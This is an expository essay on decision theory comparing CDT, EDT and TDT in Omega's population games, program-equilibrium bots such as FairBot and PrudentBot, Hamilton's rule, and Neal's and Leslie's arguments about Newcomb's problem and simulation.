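### Four games against four standards

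Omega's three-player game fails all the standards discussed here, because the players read each other's source code. A program that behaves exactly like a CliqueBot but has different code gets no cooperation from CliqueBots. TDT agents also respond to more than behaviour, since each cooperates only if another player's choice is linked to its own. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that he had designed TDT for simpler dilemmas, in which Omega responds only to what the agent does or would do. The players also have unequal opportunities. If the other two players are a TDT agent and a DefectBot, a TDT agent meets one cooperator, while a DefectBot meets none.

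None of the four games meets every standard, and a game that did could not distinguish CDT from LDT. If payoffs depend only on the act, and an agent's output does not also affect them through copies or predictions, the two theories recommend the same choice.

| Game | Only the act matters | Only what the agent does or would do matters | The same output earns every theory the same | Equal opportunities, as Wells defines them |
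|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem in a population, with an Omega that studies each player | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-player game with visible code | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden-code tournament, each contestant against the same 98 LDT agents | Yes | Yes, as worded | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent | Yes | Yes, as worded | No | Yes |

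## Which results depend on acausal reasoning?

Omega rewards its players causally. When an agent cooperates, Omega registers the choice and creates the children, just as it fills a box that the player later opens. Only the link between two agents' choices, or between a choice and a prediction of it, can be acausal. There are four such links, and some of them require no acausal reasoning.

| Link | Where it appears | Is it causal? |
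|---|---|---|
| The same computation runs twice | Twin dilemma, three-player game, hidden-code games, Psy-Kosh's deciders | No |
| One agent reads another's code | Three-player game, tournaments between programs | Yes for whoever writes the code, no for the running program |
| Like types meet more often than chance | None of Omega's games, which draw players at random | No, but it needs no reasoning either |
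| The predictor simulates the player | Some versions of Newcomb's problem | Yes for the simulated player, no for the real one |

The three-player game combines two of these links. A TDT agent reads the other players' code to learn which of them are TDT agents, and the shared computation then links its choice to theirs. In the hidden-code games, TDT agents rely only on the shared computation.

An agent's code is a common cause of the agent's act and the response of anyone who reads the code, like the predictee's type in Albert and Heiner's causal analysis. Whoever writes the code therefore causally affects both choices. But once others have read the code, nothing the running program does can affect their response.

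### One trio under three theories

Suppose Omega draws a DefectBot and two copies of a reasoning agent, with the original payoffs of 2 and 3. Each copy gets 3 children if the other copy cooperates, plus 2 if it defects itself.

A CDT agent gives its copy some fixed probability r of cooperating and compares

- cooperating: 3r
- defecting: 3r + 2

It defects, whatever r is. An EDT agent uses two probabilities, a that the copy cooperates if it does, and b that the copy cooperates if it defects. It compares

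- cooperating: 3a
- defecting: 3b + 2

For exact copies, a is 1 and b is 0, so the EDT agent compares 3 with 2 and cooperates, as a TDT agent does.

EDT agents would therefore have the same fertilities worked out earlier for TDT agents, and would settle at the same even split with DefectBots. The game can distinguish EDT and TDT from CDT, but not from each other.

EDT and TDT could recommend different choices if an agent worked out its copy's choice before making its own. An EDT agent would then learn nothing more about the copy from its own act, so it would defect. A TDT agent might still treat the copy's choice as depending on its own computation. But exact copies can't work out each other's choices first, because if each began by running the other's code to the end, neither would finish.

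If the other agent is an imperfect copy whose choice matches the EDT agent's with probability m, the EDT agent cooperates in this trio only if m exceeds 5/6. If another imperfect copy replaces the DefectBot, m only has to exceed 2/3.

### Behaviour without the reasoning

A very short program can match the TDT agents in this game. It cooperates if at least one of the other two players is the same program, and otherwise defects. It is a less strict CliqueBot and does not compare outcomes. In a population that otherwise contains only DefectBots, it makes the same choices as a TDT agent in every trio, so it has the same fertility and the population ends up at the same even split.

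TDT agents and the short program fare differently if defecting earns 200 and cooperating gives each other player 199. The TDT agents stop cooperating in trios with a DefectBot, and they drive the DefectBots out. The short program behaves as before. In a trio with one copy and a DefectBot, it gets 199, where a DefectBot in its place would get 200. With two copies, it gets 398, where a DefectBot would get 598. It never does better than a DefectBot, so it dies out.

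An Omega that varied the payoffs would therefore favour TDT agents over this program. It would still be selecting for behaviour, since a longer program that looked up the right choice for each set of payoffs would do as well as TDT. Selection can show that the choices TDT recommends succeed in a certain range of games, but not that an agent must reason acausally to make them.

### Programs that read each other

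In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read one another before they move. He called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different program.

In the two-player version of Omega's game, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If your opponent submits this program, you get 3 by submitting it too. If you submit any other program, your opponent's program defects, so you get at most 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, and each gets 3.

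A designer who follows CDT can accept every step of this argument, because it only requires holding the opponent's program fixed and considering what one's own submission will cause. The designers needn't resemble each other or regard their decisions as linked. They do need to expect each other to submit the right program, because two DefectBots are also in equilibrium.

Programs in Omega's populations change through inheritance and mutation instead of design, but a change to an agent's code still causes the agents that read it to respond differently. The CliqueBots' victory in the three-player game therefore doesn't depend on acausal reasoning by anyone.

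#### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues offer FairBot as an alternative to programs that cooperate only with identical code. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

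Two FairBots seem to face a circle, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Given enough time, each FairBot finds the proof it needs.

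The two programs don't have to be identical. Different people could write them in different programming languages, provided that each program can reason about what the other does.

FairBots also cooperate with CooperateBots, which they could have exploited. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBots and other PrudentBots but defects against CooperateBots.

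The idea extends to trios of programs that each cooperate only if they can prove that both other players cooperate. By the same argument, three such programs cooperate and get 6 children each, even if their code differs. If one of the three is a DefectBot, the other two defect, as CliqueBots would. If one is a CooperateBot, all three cooperate and get 6 each, whereas CliqueBots would defect because its code differs from theirs.

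Neither FairBot's act causes the other's, so their cooperation rests on a logical link between their choices. But each FairBot follows a fixed rule instead of comparing what would follow from cooperating or defecting, and its designer can choose that rule for purely causal reasons.

#### Do TDT agents have to be exact copies?

In the discussion under the three-player puzzle, Vladimir Nesov doubted that TDT agents who weren't exact copies could assume they would all make the same choice. He thought nobody had specified TDT well enough to settle the matter. He considered the argument for cooperating in symmetric cases to be basically Hofstadter's superrationality, with nothing specific to TDT. In other cases, he expected that a well-designed TDT agent wouldn't always cooperate with other TDT agents.

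He accepted that the puzzle itself avoids the problem. Each TDT agent wants children of its own, so their goals differ slightly, but the game stays the same if two of them swap places and goals. The doubt applies to TDT agents whose positions differ. One reader took Nesov to mean that an agent with a stronger bargaining position might extract concessions from a weaker one, and suggested that belonging to a more numerous kind of TDT agent might strengthen an agent's position.

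Another reader replied that symmetry was convenient but not necessary. If you can read the other agent's code and find that it will cooperate if you do, it doesn't matter whether it resembles you. FairBots support this reply, since they cooperate without being identical. But they only choose between cooperating and defecting, and they have no way to decide who should concede more when the gains can be divided in several ways.

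*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to games that aren't symmetric, but the equilibrium it defines doesn't exist in every game.

### When like meets like

Cooperators can also do well because they meet each other unusually often. In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that the fitness of a type under such pairing has the same form as EDT's expected utility. Let p(B|A) be the probability that an agent of type A meets one of type B. The fitness of type A is then

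the sum, over every type B, of p(B|A) × A's payoff against B

An EDT agent calculates the value of an act in the same way, but with acts in place of types and its own probabilities in place of frequencies. If pairing is random, p(B|A) is B's share of the population, so the other player's type is independent of one's own. A CDT agent assumes this independence when it holds the other player's choice fixed.

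Hamilton's rule about when natural selection favours altruism follows in a few steps. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c children and gives its partner b. Cooperators then gain b × p(C|C) − c on average from playing, and defectors gain b × p(C|D), where C and D stand for the two types. Cooperators do better when

(p(C|C) − p(C|D)) × b > c

The difference in brackets is Hamilton's relatedness, r, which measures how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to meet a cooperator. The condition then becomes rb > c.

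In the two-player version of Omega's game, cooperating costs 2 and gives 3, so CooperateBots would beat DefectBots if r exceeded 2/3. In the three-player game, cooperating gives 3 to each of two others, so r only has to exceed 1/3. Suppose the two types are equally common, and Omega fills each of the other places with the player's own type 40% of the time and at random otherwise. CooperateBots then have a fertility of 4.2 and DefectBots 3.8. CooperateBots spread even though they know nothing about their opponents and don't reason.

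Omega draws players at random, so in a large population a cooperator is no more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator, and r is zero. If Omega draws without replacement from 50 agents of each type, r is slightly negative, at −1/99, because no agent can meet itself. TDT agents in the two-player game succeed by reading the other player's code and helping only other TDT agents, not by meeting each other more often.

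In hidden-code games, TDT agents can't cooperate only with each other, so assortment would help them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The TDT agents that lose to CDT agents under random pairing would therefore win if the assortment coefficient r exceeded 1/2.

#### A warning about averages

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes pairs of embezzlers who face the twin dilemma's payoffs. Each can leave in place a $1 million payment to the other or replace it with $1,000 for themselves. If Omega paired them at random, defectors would average $1,000 more than cooperators. But Neal points out that cooperators can average more than defectors if the embezzlers belong to different groups and are paired only within their own group.

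For example, suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size cooperate. Cooperators average $820,000 overall and defectors $181,000, because most cooperators belong to the group with more cooperators. Yet within each group, defectors get $1,000 more. Neal concludes that a selfish embezzler should defect, since it can't choose its group.

If winnings turn into children who stay in their parents' group, the cooperative group soon makes up nearly the whole population. With so few people in the other group, cooperators lose their advantage in whom they meet, and defectors slowly replace them. A type's higher average payoff doesn't show that its choice causes that payoff, or even that the type will last.

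### Predicting a choice without simulating it

Neal thinks the right answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. He first describes a predictor that somebody could build today. It sorts people into categories by their background or crude measurements of their brains, and it uses data on how often people in each category take one box. To collect the data, its builder would have to deceive some people into thinking it could already predict their choices.

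In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor guesses the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can correctly predict 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers if it fills the box always for the second category and 13.9% of the time for the first.

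| Category | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% take one box | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| 55% take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everybody | $770,000 | $231,000 |

As with the embezzlers, one-boxers do better overall but worse within each category. If children inherited both their parents' category and their parents' choice, the second category would soon dominate, and two-boxers would gradually spread within it. If Omega instead studies each player's own way of choosing, there is no such category in which the two types do similarly well.

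Neal recommends taking both boxes here. A person's background influences both the choice and the prediction, much as a gene influences both chewing gum and throat abscesses in Yudkowsky's example. The background may be complicated and unknown, but Neal argues that if you learned exactly how it had shaped the prediction, you would take both boxes whatever you found, so you should take both without finding out.

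Ahmed had already rejected this form of argument in 2014. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you learn about the common cause. He regards the decisions before and after you learn this as different problems, and assuming that the difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong.

EDT and CDT conflict here only if the player doesn't know their category or doesn't know how often the predictor fills the box for it. A player who knows both learns nothing more about the box from their choice, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well. Neal suggests that the predictor could use categories that people know little about, such as gene variants.

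He also describes an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor works like the majority-guessing Omega. For example, you might know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but not which. If you regard yourself as typical and have no other evidence, your own choice is 80% likely to match the majority's. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But selection favours two-boxers, as with that Omega, even though each of them expects to be poor.

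### What if you might be the simulation?

Neal argues that a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He also assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which an accurate simulation of a person is conscious. A player facing such a predictor therefore can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

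Suppose you consider both equally likely, and want the real player to do well either way. If you are real, taking only one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real player's box. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT itself recommends one-boxing if you assign a probability above 1/1,001 to being the simulation.

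Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $999,000 more than two-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect. This is twice the figure under CDT, because CDT includes only what one of the two players causes, while EDT also includes what the other will probably do. Both theories recommend the same choice, so a population game can't distinguish between them.

The argument seems to extend to Topper's Transparent Newcomb runs, if his 99% accurate predictor works by simulation. A CDT agent that sees two full boxes might still be the simulated agent. If the prizes are 10,000 and 1,000 and the agent has even odds of being simulated, it expects to gain 4,500 by leaving the smaller prize. Topper's CDT agents took both boxes because he programmed them to ignore this possibility.

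#### Objections to Neal's argument

Neal acknowledges that someone might not count this as Newcomb's problem, because players in the standard version are sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and here they aren't. If that certainty is required, Neal would say that near-perfect prediction is impossible in a true Newcomb problem.

The argument also depends on what the simulated player wants. If it cares only about its own future, it has nothing to gain from the real player's money. CDT then tells it to decide as if it were real, and to take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks almost the same thoughts as the real player and may be the real player. He doubts it is even coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But Omega's agents care only about their own children, and it is unclear whether a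 simulated agent would count the real agent's children as its own.

Someone who doesn't think simulations are conscious can also resist the argument that they might be the simulation, because they know they are conscious. Neal would then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and would take both boxes.

The claim that accurate prediction requires simulation is hardest to defend when the players are programs. A FairBot can prove what another program will do without running it. A CDT agent that knew Omega had predicted it by proof would have no reason to think it was in a simulation. It would take both boxes and find the opaque one empty, while a TDT agent would take one box and get the million. Neal limits his conclusions to human players. He notes that a predictor could copy a program exactly and run the copy on a faster computer, and he doubts whether the right choice for a program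 is the same as for a person.

#### Several simulations

If simulations are unreliable, the predictor might run several and go by the majority. Neal considers three simulations of a player who takes one box with probability p, each time at random. The majority takes one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real player then averages q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The best p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. This averages eight cents more than always taking one box. Randomising helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. The gain grows with the small prize. If the transparent box holds $100,000, the best strategy is to take both boxes about 1.7% of the time, which averages $843 more than always taking one.

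Neal takes this as evidence against treating the real and simulated players as one person who must make a single choice. The players do better when they follow the same rule but sometimes act differently, as Hofstadter's players did in the billion-dollar telegram puzzle.

A player that doesn't know which of the four it is can reach the same rule. Taking one box costs $1,000 if it is the real player, which has probability 1/4. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

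¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at Neal's best p, and a player that strays slightly from that value has reason to return to it. But two-boxing can also be stable. If a CDT agent expects all the others to take both boxes, p is zero and the other two simulations never disagree. Its own choice can't fill the box, so it takes both boxes, and the real player gets $1,000. So CDT agents can settle on the worse outcome even when they know they may be simulations, just as Psy-Kosh's deciders could all settle on "yea". An agent that chooses one policy for all four players avoids this because it compares a payoff of about $1 million with one of $1,000.

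#### Betting on the predictor

Neal also applies his argument to a problem Ahmed devised to show that CDT's followers can be criticised for passing up money too. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the player must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

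Whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right pays $50 less than taking both and betting that it was wrong. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was right also pays $50 less than taking one and betting that it was wrong. Yet if the predictor is more than 75% accurate, a CDT agent that has already chosen its boxes bets that the predictor was right, and so gets $50 less than it could have.

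Neal replies that a predictor using categories couldn't reach the required accuracy. A CDT agent choosing a plan in advance would keep changing its mind, because favouring any plan would make another look better, so its final choice would be effectively random. Only a simulation could predict that choice. But if the player may be the simulation, CDT and EDT both favour taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which is worth about $125.

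### Ensuring without causing

*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) defends one-boxing without supposing that the player might be a simulation. Leslie imagines meeting his double in a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird. He doesn't cause the second throw, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone.

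Leslie called this "quasi-causation". He meant that if he were to throw, his double would throw too, not only that his throw is evidence of his double's. Quasi-causation also runs both ways, since the double ensures Leslie's throw just as much as Leslie ensures the double's.

Quasi-causation can even run backwards in time. Suppose a predictor has a computer model of Leslie that works faster than Leslie does. By taking one box, Leslie quasi-causes the model to have taken one box earlier, and the model's choice then causes the predictor to fill the real box. Only the step between Leslie and the model is acausal, and the steps after it are ordinary causation.

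Leslie and Neal both take one box when the predictor uses a good simulation, but their reasons differ. Suppose you learn for certain that you are the real player, perhaps because the simulation left out some detail of the room that didn't affect its choice. On Neal's reasoning, you can no longer cause the box to be full, so you should take both. On Leslie's, you should still take one, because your choosing it ensures that the simulation made the same choice. Only Leslie's answer depends on acausal reasoning, and it is the answer TDT gives.

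Leslie answers two-boxers, who argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction was, with the example of an actor who tries to imitate you in a Prisoner's Dilemma and fails 8% of the time. Your choice influences the actor's, so you would be foolish to defect on the grounds that defecting gives you more whatever the actor does. Leslie sees no reason to act differently when a computer model matches your choice equally often but your choice has no causal influence on it. A defender of CDT can accept his verdict about the actor and reject the comparison, because the two cases differ in whether your choice has a causal influence, and that is the difference that matters under CDT.

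Leslie thought that even a weak link should affect a decision. Nozick had presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and Leslie replied that he would not.

Leslie held that quasi-causation links behaviour that has similar causes, not the causes themselves. If identical twins share a gene that makes them act alike, one twin's behaviour can quasi-cause the other's. But if the gene also causes a disease, one twin's choice to act as carriers do doesn't give the other twin the disease. TDT treats the gum-chewing case in the same way. Leslie's link is still broader than TDT's shared computation, because he was willing to apply the idea to a pack of wolves, or to two similar marbles that bounce to a similar height.

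The idea's breadth causes trouble when he applies it to elections. He argues that by voting, he ensures that some people like him, perhaps hundreds, vote too. He concedes that some of them would support the other party, but expects his own party's supporters to resemble him more closely.

Neal describes a voter for whom the opposite is true. She is tolerant, which inclines people towards the liberal candidate, and conscientious, which inclines them towards the conservative. She supports the liberal. However, she thinks that her decision whether to vote is evidence only about what other conscientious people will do, and most of them are conservatives. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home to avoid learning that the conservatives are voting. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. Leslie would have to give her the same advice if her conscientiousness makes her and the conservatives decide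 alike. A TDT agent in her place would first have to determine whether it and the conservatives are running the same computation.
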